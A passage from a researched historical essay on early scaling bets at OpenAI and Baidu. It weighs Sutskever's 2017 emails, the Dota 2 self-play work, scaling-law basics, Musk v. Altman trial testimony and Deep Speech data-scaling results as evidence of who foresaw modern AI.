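# Early bets on scaling at OpenAI and other labs: did practitioners foresee modern AI?

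## What it means to foresee an AI system, and what would count as evidence

Chatbots such as ChatGPT came out of scaling, which means training larger neural networks on more data with more computation, while changing the method little. Several laboratories committed a large share of their money, staff or computers to scaling before anyone knew whether it would work. OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, is the best-known case. The Chinese search company Baidu and the Google-owned labs Google Brain and DeepMind also trained networks that were very large for their time. People who worked at these organizations often say they saw modern AI coming, but it is not obvious how much that means.

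Dario Amodei has claimed this foresight as plainly as anyone. He was vice president of research at OpenAI until he left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, which trains the Claude models. In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that in 2019 and 2020 he and a group of OpenAI colleagues were "among the first to recognize" scaling laws, the regular patterns by which AI systems improve with more computation and data. He said the group measured these trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that they would continue at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. He also said that OpenAI's leadership broadly agreed, while many people inside and outside the company did not. He had told Fortune (2023) much the same. Interviewers tend to start from the claim instead of testing it. In his first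 question on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host described Amodei as one of the very few people who had seen scaling coming for years.

### Networks, loss and the power law

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units, and adjustable numbers called parameters determine what it does. A language model is a neural network that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and developers average this over a large body of text. An average loss of 4 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 55, and a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20. Pre-training is the first and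 largest stage of training, in which the model learns only to make these predictions.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation, repeated in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

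A network's design is called its architecture. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, so it can't start a step until it has finished the one before. The transformer, an architecture Google researchers published in June 2017, lets each position in a text draw directly on any earlier one. It processes all the positions in a training text at once, which makes it much easier to spread the work over many chips. Today's language models build on transformers.

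A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to model size, data or compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

C is the compute, A sets the starting height and α sets how fast the loss falls. The constant L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers usually interpret this floor as the entropy of natural text, which exists because no reader can fully predict what people write next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), the OpenAI paper behind Amodei's claim, used a simpler version with no floor.

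Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 2, α is 0.05, a model that costs $10,000 to train has a loss of 4, and training cost is proportional to compute.

| Training cost | Compute, relative to the first model | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| $100,000 | 10 | 1.78 | 3.78 |
| $1 million | 100 | 1.59 | 3.59 |
| $10 million | 1,000 | 1.42 | 3.42 |
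| $10 billion | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Each tenfold increase removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, so halving that loss takes a millionfold increase. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor forms a straight line, so a researcher can draw the line through results from a few cheap models and extend it to forecast the loss of an expensive one.

*From Approximation to Emergence* says the scaling relation often holds over "large but finite regimes", so anyone who extends the line beyond the measured range is making a bet. The formula also can't be used to work out what a model with a loss of 3 can do that a model with a loss of 3.4 can't. Two people in 2019 could have accepted the same line and disagreed about whether reaching the far end of it was worth $10 billion. Amodei claims to have been right about the line and, much more boldly, to have been right that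 it would lead to abilities that would matter to the economy and to national security.

### Four things a person could foresee

"Seeing modern AI coming" can mean any of these:

- **Scale:** that larger networks, more data and more compute would keep paying off.
- **Architecture:** which network design would make use of the scale.
- **Route:** which kind of training would lead towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). Predicting text is one candidate. Self-play, in which an agent improves by competing against copies of itself, is another.
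- **Timing:** when particular abilities would arrive.

A person can be right about scale and miss everything else. On 12 July 2017, Ilya Sutskever emailed his OpenAI co-founders Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, and OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Its claims about scale hold up very well today. Sutskever argued that neural networks had always been the right idea and had only lacked modern hardware, and that no amount of cleverness would produce AGI on computers that were too slow. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs (the chips labs use to train networks) to 5,000 as soon as possible, and to increase hardware spending exponentially every year.

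Sutskever did not name an architecture, which is more an omission than an error. The transformer had been public for a month, but the published text of the email doesn't mention it. He listed several key ideas that he thought were still missing and trusted that experiments would turn up the right algorithm. He expected to find it within two to four more years of experiments in a "competitive multiagent simulation", meaning self-play, but the field took a different route. His dates were less accurate than his account of the route. He wrote that within three years robotics should be completely solved, AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem and AIs should consistently win programming competitions. None of that had happened by July 2020. He also expected convincing chatbots by then, and that prediction came closer, depending on the standard for "convincing". At the end of the email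 he promised a complete solution by the end of August to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Researchers were still working on that problem years later.

It would be unfair to judge this email only by its paragraphs on hardware, which make it look prophetic, or only by its dates, which make it look foolish. Amodei's claim needs the same care. By 2019 the transformer was public and OpenAI was already training language models on it, so his claim is about scale and, to some extent, timing. He recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 his group expected models to earn billions of dollars and help write code within five years. His claim describes a smaller feat than picking out scale, transformers and text prediction in 2014 would have been. "Among the first" also needs qualifying, because *Scaling Properties of Speech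 Language Models* credits Hestness and colleagues with showing in 2017 that performance changes predictably with model size, data and compute, three years before Kaplan and colleagues published.

### What would follow for safety research

The history bears on more than who deserves credit. If people inside the labs saw the future of AI and nobody else could have, that would count heavily against research on AI safety by people who don't work there. Spelled out, the argument goes:

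1. Insiders, the people doing or directing research in the labs that trained the largest models of their day, foresaw modern AI.
2. Their foresight rested on experience or information that outsiders lacked.
3. Outsiders therefore could not have matched it.
4. So safety research done at a distance from the labs was bound to aim badly.

Documents written before modern AI arrived would support the claim that insiders foresaw it if their predictions of scale, route and rough timing were correct. Emails like Sutskever's weaken the claim because they are evidence of foresight about scale alone. A selection effect also weakens it, because interviewers seek out the people whose bets succeeded, and hardly anyone collects the confident memos of labs that bet on something else.

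The claim that insiders had special information would gain support if their confidence turned out to come from unpublished measurements, or from watching models improve week by week. Amodei's own account contains some evidence against it. If many people inside OpenAI doubted the scaling hypothesis, access to the lab was not enough to produce the belief, and judgment or temperament must also have played a part. At least one person outside the labs also knew of results before they were published. Kaplan and colleagues thank Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, for comments on drafts of their paper. However, she had to know the right people to see a draft, which gives the claim some support.

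Even if insiders relied on private information, outsiders might have been able to reach the same conclusion from published papers. The best evidence that they could have would be an outsider's dated statement of that conclusion, with reasons, made about as long before it was generally accepted as the insiders' statements were. If a thorough search found no such statement, that would be weak evidence that outsiders could not have reached the conclusion, because people often don't do things they could have done.

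The last step assumes that useful safety work depends on guessing the details of future systems. Some of it surely does, since a method for overseeing an agent that learned by self-play may be no use for a language model. But work on how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do might still be useful even if researchers guessed wrong about both the system's architecture and the route to building it. And if the obstacle is what the philosopher Toby Ord calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of directing work well at a problem that is still far off, insiders face it too.

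### Ranking the evidence

Evidence about foresight is useful when it comes from someone who could not yet know the outcome and had something to lose by being wrong. By that standard, records from the time are the best evidence, followed by money spent, sworn testimony, and finally interviews given years later.

Sutskever's statements show why the date of a statement matters. In February 2016, when OpenAI was two months old, he told Musk that powerful ideas come from top people and that massive clusters of computers "play a less important role", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which a reader of the court documents compiled. By July 2017 he was writing that hardware defines which breakthroughs are possible. In 2026, as a witness in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he told jurors that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer", because the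 brain is a big computer, according to Daily Sabah's *Can anything but profit, investment steer AI?*. The testimony is consistent with the 2017 email, and he called the idea a realisation, but a reader couldn't tell from the testimony alone that he had once ranked computers below ideas.

People can also misremember the order of events. In Sutskever's account in the same report, discussion of a for-profit company began with OpenAI's victory in the video game Dota 2 on 11 August 2017. But Brockman's text messages of 13 July, which OpenAI published, already describe a conversation with Musk about giving up the nonprofit structure. The difference of a month hardly matters here, but it is the kind of error to expect from hindsight, because people who know how events turned out remember them as tidier, and their own expectations as firmer, than they were.

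Records from the time have faults too. Sutskever was asking for money in his July email, so he had good reason to stress hardware to the man who might pay for it. The parties to a lawsuit also decide which documents the public sees, and a sentence from 2017 is good evidence of what someone thought then only if the surrounding text is also available. OpenAI released the email during its dispute with Musk, with passages blacked out. Local News Matters reported that Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman on the witness stand about entries in his private journal. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* objects to how Musk's court filing quoted the journal.

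Spending is harder to misrepresent afterwards than beliefs are. A lab that spends most of its budget on computers believes in computing, whatever its founders say later. But the accounts don't show which approach the lab favoured, because a dollar for Dota 2 and a dollar for language models look the same. The figures can also be unreliable. Brockman testified that OpenAI's computing costs had risen from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*. But OpenAI's *Form 990 (2017)*, its tax return for that year, lists all of its programme spending, salaries included, as $28,459,690. Brockman may have rounded up, or he may have counted computing at its list price, since in September 2016 Altman forwarded draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of compute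 for $10 million. Neither document settles the question. The discrepancy is too small to affect the trend, but it matters for estimating what share of its resources OpenAI was betting on computing in 2017.

Sworn testimony is subject to cross-examination and penalties for lying, but some witnesses in this trial had a great deal at stake. Brockman disclosed on the stand that his share of OpenAI is worth almost $30 billion (The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*), and Musk owns a competitor. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that two former OpenAI board members spoke of concerns about Altman's truthfulness. In closing, Musk's lawyer told the jury that the defendants "absolutely need you to believe Sam Altman" (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman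 Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). The jury never had to decide whether it believed Altman, because it found that Musk had sued too late. The judge dismissed Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, three weeks after the trial opened (the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026), so no court has ruled on whose version of OpenAI's early years is right.

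Testimony is stronger evidence when it concerns what other people believed. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the jury that most people at Microsoft were "very skeptical" of OpenAI's claims when the company decided to invest, according to Daily Sabah. The remark deserves somewhat less weight because it makes those who backed the investment look good, and Microsoft was a defendant. But many of his colleagues could contradict it if it were false.

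People giving interviews aren't under oath and usually don't face a hostile questioner, and a reputation for foresight is commercially valuable to the head of an AI company. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei used the success of his earlier predictions to support new ones. He argued that the same trends pointed to models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two to four years, and he put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent. He also said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. That prediction has a clear deadline, but he didn't say whose code he meant, and one company's programmers could reach 90 percent long before programmers elsewhere.

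People's recollections also vary with the question they are asked. Amodei placed the recognition of scaling laws in 2019 and 2020 when he spoke to the Council. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he says he noticed scaling while working on speech recognition at Baidu, which he joined in late 2014. When the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) asked what had made him so confident, he named GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. These accounts can all be true, since a person may notice a pattern, come to trust it years later and only then measure it properly. But his lead time differs by about five years depending on which date is used, and a record from 2014 or 2015 would be far better evidence for the early date than anything he has said since.

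## OpenAI from 2015 to 2018: large-scale compute and self-play in games

Sutskever believed in big neural networks before OpenAI existed. In December 2014, when he worked at Google, he spoke at the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) about a network he and two colleagues had trained to translate English into French. He ended by telling the audience that anyone who trains a very big network on a very big dataset is "guaranteed" to succeed.

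Sutskever's argument started from the slowness of neurons, which fire at most about 100 times a second. People can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, long enough for a neuron to fire only about ten times. The brain must therefore do the job in about ten steps, with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel at each step. An artificial network with ten layers also works in ten steps, so he concluded that a big enough one could do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second.

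This is a decent argument that a suitable network exists, at least if artificial neurons are about as capable as real ones. It gives no reason to think that training would find the right parameters. Sutskever's confidence that it would had to come from experience, since networks had recently been learning many of the tasks for which researchers had enough examples. The argument also covers only tasks that people can do in a tenth of a second, which excludes work such as proving a theorem.

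Ten years later the conference gave the translation paper an award for lasting influence, and Sutskever reviewed his old slides in his acceptance talk. He thought the 2014 claim about big networks and big datasets had held up. But transformers had replaced the recurrent network he used, and he now considered it unwise to have split that network across several GPUs, with one layer on each. He also expected pre-training in its current form to end, because computers keep improving while there is only one internet to take text from.

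### People before computers

OpenAI's founders first put their effort into hiring, rather than into buying computers to test Sutskever's claim. On 11 December 2015, the day they announced the organization, Musk told the new staff by email that recruiting the best people was their most important consideration. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to a post that OpenAI (2024) published that March, when it was about to ask a court to dismiss Musk's claims. Musk told them to announce $1 billion, so that they wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. The nonprofit ended up raising less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

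In February 2016 Brockman asked Musk for guidance on pay. He was offering new researchers a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, but big companies were paying some of the people he wanted two or three times as much. Musk told him to go higher, and neither man mentioned computers in the exchange.

Two days before Brockman's email, Sutskever had ranked clusters of computers below ideas. Musk had told him he was surprised that the field was taking so long to "figure out concepts", and that linking many deep networks together sounded like the right approach. Sutskever replied, in an email that OpenAI later published, that concepts were only one of several problems between them and human-level AI. He listed unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), transfer learning (using what a system learned on one task to do another) and lifetime learning, and said the field was doing badly with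 language. He thought they couldn't build AI yet because they lacked key ideas, and he couldn't tell whether their computers were also too slow.

This is compatible with his 2014 talk, which was about tasks for which someone has collected a large dataset. A person can believe that scale will solve every such task without believing that it will produce AGI. But two months after OpenAI was founded, its chief scientist did not think scale was the main thing missing. He was right that unsupervised learning mattered, though he did not yet know that the form that would work was predicting unlabelled text.

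OpenAI wanted computing power in 2016. When Musk objected to the promotional duties in that September's draft deal with Microsoft, Altman explained that he had originally wanted only donations of spare computing time, but his team had asked for more certainty about capacity. The price, ten million dollars over three years, was large for a nonprofit of OpenAI's size. Still, both men treated computing power as a supply that researchers needed, and neither suggested that the amount would decide whether OpenAI succeeded.

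### What changed in 2017

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman the first of a planned series of fortnightly updates, with compute at the top. He explained that a lab can use a cluster to run many separate experiments at once or to run a single big experiment quickly, and he attributed 95% of progress to big experiments run quickly. He gave no method for the figure, which can't be a measurement, but his reasoning was careful.

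He wrote that in the past nobody could use a large cluster efficiently for a single experiment. Google's extra machines let it run more experiments than a university could, but this was "not a great advantage", so academic labs kept up. Recently, many groups had learned to combine hundreds of GPUs and CPUs to run a single experiment 100 times larger than one machine could handle in a similar time. As a result, the smallest cluster a lab needed to be competitive had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

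The usual way to train one network on many GPUs is to give each GPU a copy of the network and different examples. Each GPU calculates how the parameters should change, the GPUs average these changes, and every copy applies the average before the next round. The averaging takes time, so doubling the number of GPUs normally gives less than double the speed. In his July email, Sutskever pointed to a Facebook paper in which an image classifier was trained on up to 256 GPUs with almost none of this loss. He also cited Google's use of about 100 times the normal amount of compute to search automatically for a better network design, which researchers usually do themselves.

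So Sutskever could reasonably have considered people more important than computing clusters in early 2016 and reversed himself 16 months later. The people choosing the experiments mattered most as long as a big cluster only let a lab run more of them. Later, some experiments were too large to attempt without such a cluster. Both results he cited were public, so an attentive outsider could have followed this part of his reasoning.

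Outsiders would have found it harder to learn how many chips Sutskever's competitors had. He estimated that Google Brain owned around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI lab 15,000 to 20,000, and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Brain for its Go program AlphaGo. OpenAI had 600. He estimated that reaching 5,000 would cost no more than $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million to run it over the following year. OpenAI spent about $28.5 million on its programmes in all of 2017, so he was asking for roughly 60% of a year's budget. Musk told Brockman the next day to do what they needed to do about GPUs, according to text messages in the same OpenAI release.

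Sutskever also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". OpenAI was considering a merger with Cerebras, a start-up designing an unusually large AI chip. He thought that if the design was real, exclusive access to it would put OpenAI far ahead. By 20 July he was listing merger terms among the next things to negotiate, but the merger never happened.

He thought OpenAI needed more than hardware. He compared computers to particle accelerators, because physics is about more than accelerators, but a physicist whose accelerator is too small has no chance of figuring out how the universe works. He had noticed that breakthroughs in AI tended to come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If a run takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were testing, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. This was why he wrote that hardware defines which breakthroughs are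 possible. The pattern didn't last, since labs later trained their largest language models for months.

Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla the year before, went further in an email to Musk on 31 January 2018, which became public through the lawsuit. He wrote that compute was probably necessary "and possibly even sufficient" for AGI. He argued that the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s, that any lab could copy an algorithmic advance from a published paper almost immediately, and that such advances achieved nothing without scale. Karpathy's view of scale looks better today than Sutskever's more cautious one. But he also concluded that OpenAI couldn't compete with Google unless it attached itself to Tesla, and he saw no other way to reach Google's level of funding within a decade. OpenAI found another large funder in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion.

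Musk agreed about the cost but was even more pessimistic. In December 2018 he told his former colleagues that without a dramatic change, their chance of being relevant next to Google was 0%, "Not 1%", and that they needed billions of dollars a year. People who agreed about the need for compute could still be badly wrong about who would be able to pay for it.

OpenAI's leaders now describe the change of 2017 as larger and earlier than their emails show. In the March 2024 post, OpenAI dates the realisation to early 2017 and says everyone then understood that "billions of dollars per year" would be necessary. The oldest published email that supports this is from June. In July, Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion in total. At the end of August, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reported that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to start by raising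 much more than $100 million, because the data centre alone would cost that much. She suggested a first round of $200 million to $1 billion. An exponential increase would eventually have reached billions a year, so the 2024 account isn't absurd. But the annual figure closely resembles the one in Musk's email of December 2018, and OpenAI may have mistakenly dated it to 2017.

OpenAI's commitment to large-scale compute began in 2017. The founders said as much in the March 2019 draft announcement of their new "capped-profit" company, writing that the growth of compute in the field had forced them to scale much faster than they had planned when they started OpenAI.

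### The Dota 2 bots

Sutskever concluded from published papers that bigger experiments were possible, and he and his colleagues seem to have concluded from OpenAI's own work on Dota 2 that making experiments bigger kept improving the results. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Brockman testified that choosing it was his idea. OpenAI began with a simplified version that had one player on each side.

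The bot learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A neural network called the policy chooses the actions. Many CPU cores run games between copies of the policy at the same time, GPUs use the results to adjust the policy, and the improved policy then plays more games. Adding CPU cores gives the bot more games to learn from each day.

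By 12 June every Dota experiment was using more than 1,000 cores, and Sutskever reported that adding more still improved performance. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026), Brockman said at the 2026 trial that the first bot, which Jakub Pachocki trained, ran on 16 cores. He said the team doubled the cores every week and the bot got twice as good each time. The team expected this to "peter out, but it never did". Six weekly doublings turn 16 cores into 1,024, so his account fits the June email if Pachocki started around the beginning of May.

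The testimony is weak evidence for anything as precise as a scaling law. Players usually measure skill at a game with ratings, and it isn't clear what "twice as good" would mean on such a scale. The bot was also training for longer as the weeks went by, and the engineers were presumably fixing its faults, so the extra cores can't account for all the improvement. Brockman was speaking nine years later, and his words come from reporters' live notes, not an official transcript. Sutskever's sentence from June 2017 is better evidence, though it gives only the direction of the effect.

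He also said in the same update that the Dota policies were "extremely small" neural networks. OpenAI had scaled up the computation and the number of games but had barely changed the size of the network. The Dota team therefore learned that more training kept helping in one game, but very little about whether a much larger network would do better, which language models would soon depend on.

For a few months, OpenAI's staff had evidence that outsiders lacked. Outsiders could see that the bot won, but they could not rerun the training with half as many cores to see how much the cores mattered. Brockman testified that DeepMind was working on something similar with a different game but "had nothing" yet, and Lopatto and Lawler reported that this contributed to OpenAI's decision not to release its Dota technology.

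On 11 August 2017 the bot beat a top professional on a livestream from a Dota competition in Seattle. Musk emailed the others that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event". Altman's trial testimony agrees well with this email. He recalled Musk saying, immediately after the win, that they had to get more serious about raising "way more capital", according to WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026). Altman also said the world reacted less than he thought it should have, and that people inside OpenAI felt they had shown reinforcement learning could handle an enormously complex task.

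From mid-2017, OpenAI's leaders wanted to bet on scaling, but for the next year and a half they could afford only a small version of that bet. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever spent six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company and fell out over who would control it. Musk said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to the nonprofit, and he left the board in February 2018.

Dota continued to affect what they expected. In April 2018, after talking to Altman, Zilis told Musk that the five-player bot was doing better than anticipated. Its sharp improvement was making people inside OpenAI worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. The bot's weekly progress, which outsiders couldn't see, gave them good reason to be confident in compute but much less reason to be confident in games, a route the field would later largely abandon for language.

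### Self-play as the route to AGI

Sutskever had a good argument for self-play. In the June update, he called self-play in multi-agent environments "magical" because an agent's opponents are always exactly as strong as the agent needs them to be. A chess player learns little from opponents who are much stronger or much weaker. An agent that plays copies of itself is evenly matched at every stage and can win only by becoming smarter, and Sutskever saw no limit to this process.

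He also thought self-play gave researchers "something out of nothing". A competitive game can have simple rules and an immensely complex best strategy, so a lab doesn't have to collect any data. That would have been very attractive to a small nonprofit with far less data than Google. Self-play also avoids the limit that Sutskever described in 2024, the finite amount of data on the internet, because the agents generate their own experience.

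Self-play rewards an agent only for becoming good at the game, so it can produce general intelligence only if the game demands nearly everything that people can do, or if what the agent learns transfers to other tasks. Sutskever knew this, and the first missing idea he listed in July was how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another, for example by learning to count, then to multiply, then to solve word problems. OpenAI had a project on learning new games rapidly, but he admitted in June that it was "not where we want to be".

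The bot's weaknesses suggested the same problem. In July it could beat a test player ranked among the top 30 in North America, but people could still exploit it "by playing weirdly". An agent that has only played copies of itself has no practice against tactics it would never use. Eight days later, Sutskever reported that the team had fixed this. After the August match, players again found odd tactics that beat it.

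Language had a small part in this plan, and one that looks strange today. Under the heading of self-play, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI was getting agents in a simulation to develop their own language, which they would learn because it helped them cooperate and compete. The published parts of the June and July emails do not mention training a network on the enormous amount of text people had already written.

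By January 2018 Brockman was more confident. He told Musk that on the software side OpenAI had "a credible path (self-play in a competitive multiagent environment)" and that Dota and AlphaGo had validated it. He recognised only two major demonstrations of working systems in the previous five years, DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota bot. He also named eight breakthroughs that practitioners admired, including image generators, speech synthesis and machine translation, but left out the transformer, which had been published seven months earlier. He wrote that OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years.

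Altman's update of 17 December 2018 is the latest of these emails to describe OpenAI's research. He began with Dota. OpenAI planned a final tournament against professionals, after which it would "call model-free RL complete". (Model-free reinforcement learning trains an agent directly on the results of its actions, without first teaching it to predict how its environment will respond.) Next he promised demonstrations of a robot hand. Third, he wrote that OpenAI was making fast progress on language, and that he hoped it could produce short stories and "a good dialogue bot" in 2019. He also hoped this kind of unsupervised learning would lead to models that never made an image-classification mistake a person wouldn't make.

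OpenAI had published its first GPT model six months earlier and would announce GPT-2 two months later. Altman thought language was promising but gave no sign that he expected it to displace everything else on his list. The order might partly reflect Musk's interests, since he had followed Dota and robotics closely. OpenAI also redacted a passage next to the remarks on language. Even so, Altman probably wouldn't have put language third if he had already known that OpenAI's future lay in predicting text.

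### How the forecasts turned out

Sutskever's emails from June and July 2017 contain an unusual number of checkable forecasts. The first two rows below are from June and the rest are from July.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bot solves one-on-one Dota | July 2017 | It beat top players by 11 August 2017, though odd tactics still worked against it | A month late |
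| A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rotates Chinese balls | December 2017 | OpenAI announced a hand that could solve a cube in October 2019 | Nearly two years late |
| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples | End of August 2017 | In early 2018 researchers broke most of the latest defences they tested | Wrong |
| Robotics completely solved | July 2020 | Not solved; OpenAI confirmed in July 2021 that it had disbanded its robotics team | Wrong |
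| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | No neural network had done so | Wrong |
| AIs consistently win programming competitions | July 2020 | An OpenAI system solved every problem from the university world finals in September 2025 | About five years late |
| Convincing chatbots, though none that pass the Turing test | July 2020 | Chatbots could manage short, fluent conversations; ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 | Partly right |
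| Deep learning hardware gets 10 times faster each year for four to five years | 2021–2022 | Nvidia's leading chip became about 8 times faster from 2017 to 2022 | Wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 |
| An actual chance of AGI, once researchers find the algorithm | 2023–2025 at the earliest | Brockman testified in 2026 that AI was 80% of the way to AGI | Not met |
| AGI needs less than $10 billion of hardware | No date | OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026 alone | Looks too low |

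Some of these verdicts depend on interpretation. A conventional theorem-proving program had already proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, so the theorem forecast makes sense only as a claim about neural networks.

The AGI forecast was that there would be enough compute in as little as four years, and that finding the algorithm would then take two to four more years of experiments. The phrase "as little as" makes 2023 to 2025 the early end of his range, so this miss counts against him less than the others do. The $10 billion forecast is the hardest to settle, because much of what OpenAI now spends on computing goes to serving customers, and spending more than $10 billion doesn't prove that nobody could have managed with less.

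The robot hand is a good example of how the forecasts went wrong, because Sutskever underestimated the work that would remain after success in simulation. OpenAI planned to use an algorithm called HER, which learns from a failed attempt by treating whatever the robot achieved as the goal. Training would take place in simulation, where attempts are quick to run, and the result would then be moved to a physical hand. On 20 July Sutskever reported that the hand could solve a cube in simulation and predicted that the physical robot would do the same in September. That took two more years, and the hand that OpenAI announced in 2019 solved the hardest scrambles only about one time in five. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, so the network had to learn only how to handle the cube.

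Sutskever's hardware forecast matters most because several of the others depended on it. He expected chips to get ten times faster each year for four years, a 10,000-fold improvement. Nvidia's best chip of 2017 could do about 125 trillion neural-network operations a second, and its best chip of 2022 could do about 1,000 trillion. If chip prices had stayed the same, the computing he expected to buy for $1 million in 2021 would have cost more than $1 billion. Labs made up part of the difference by buying vastly more chips. Compute did grow enormously, as he predicted, but he was largely wrong about the reason, which helps explain why his estimate of the money looks so low.

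The chatbot forecast was the only one squarely about language, and the July email contains no plan for building a chatbot.

### Which emails the public has seen

OpenAI published the main emails to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. Emails about the cost of computing also helped it explain why a for-profit was needed at all, so the selection probably makes OpenAI's leaders look more preoccupied with compute than they were. It is less likely to exaggerate their foresight in general. Someone who wanted to make Sutskever look prescient would have cut both the promise about adversarial examples and the email that ranked clusters below ideas.

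Other emails came out through the court filings, including the exchange about salaries, the update of 20 July 2017, Zilis's notes and Karpathy's email. They mostly support the same chronology, but they do little to verify the wording of the main emails, because the public text of Sutskever's messages of February 2016 and of June and July 2017 comes from OpenAI's own release. One email of September 2017 appeared in both the filings and the release, and the two versions differ by a few words. The difference is unrelated to compute, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on any single phrase.

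A more serious limitation is that almost all of these emails are to or from Musk. They record what OpenAI's leaders told a donor, and researchers who disagreed about the approach had no reason to copy him in. Sutskever ended the June 2017 update by mentioning "a few more cool smaller projects" that he would describe once they had significant results. Researchers at OpenAI were already training language models by then, and their work was presumably among these projects.

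## Baidu's measurements and Amodei's internal essay on scale

Amodei came to scaling through speech recognition. According to a 2025 profile of Amodei in the newsletter Big Technology, Baidu had given Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, a $100 million budget to research and deploy AI, and Ng was hiring for a lab in Silicon Valley. Amodei's background was in biology, and the team didn't know what to do with his application. Greg Diamos, an early member, read some code Amodei had written at Stanford and encouraged the others to hire him. Amodei started in November 2014.

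### Two speech recognisers

Speech recognisers at the time were long chains of separately designed parts. One turned sound into features, others matched the features to phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the phonemes to words, and others corrected for noise or the speaker's voice. Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, replaced most of the chain with one recurrent network. The network converted a spectrogram, which records the strength of each frequency at each moment, into letters. A simple language model then fixed misspellings such as "bostin".

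The Baidu team left out LSTM units, a popular but more complex recurrent unit, because the extra calculations would have slowed training. They also collected 5,000 hours of speech from 9,600 people, which brought their total to more than 7,000 hours, and mixed in background noise to create more training data.

Hannun and colleagues' results on a standard test of telephone conversations show why few researchers would have discovered this approach by accident. When they trained the network on 300 hours of calls, its word error rate was 25.9%, much worse than the 18.4% of the best published system. Anyone with only that much data would have had good reason to keep the hand-built system. With 2,300 hours, they got the rate down to 16.0%, a new record, but they did so by averaging the outputs of four slightly larger networks, so the extra data doesn't account for all of the improvement.

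In a small test on 82 noisy recordings that the team had made, Deep Speech had an error rate of 19.1%, against 30.5% for the best commercial product. Hannun and colleagues wrote that they expected the approach to keep improving with more computing power and data. They thanked Amodei for helpful conversations, but he had only just arrived at Baidu and was not an author.

A year later, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) described a successor with up to 11 layers in *Deep Speech 2*. (The names are listed alphabetically, so Amodei's position doesn't show how much of the work was his.) A training run would have taken three to six weeks on one GPU, and the team cut this to three to five days by using 8 or 16 at once. They had about 12,000 hours of English speech, and they trained the same network on random fractions of it to test how much the quantity mattered.

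| Hours of training speech | Word error, ordinary recordings | Word error, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

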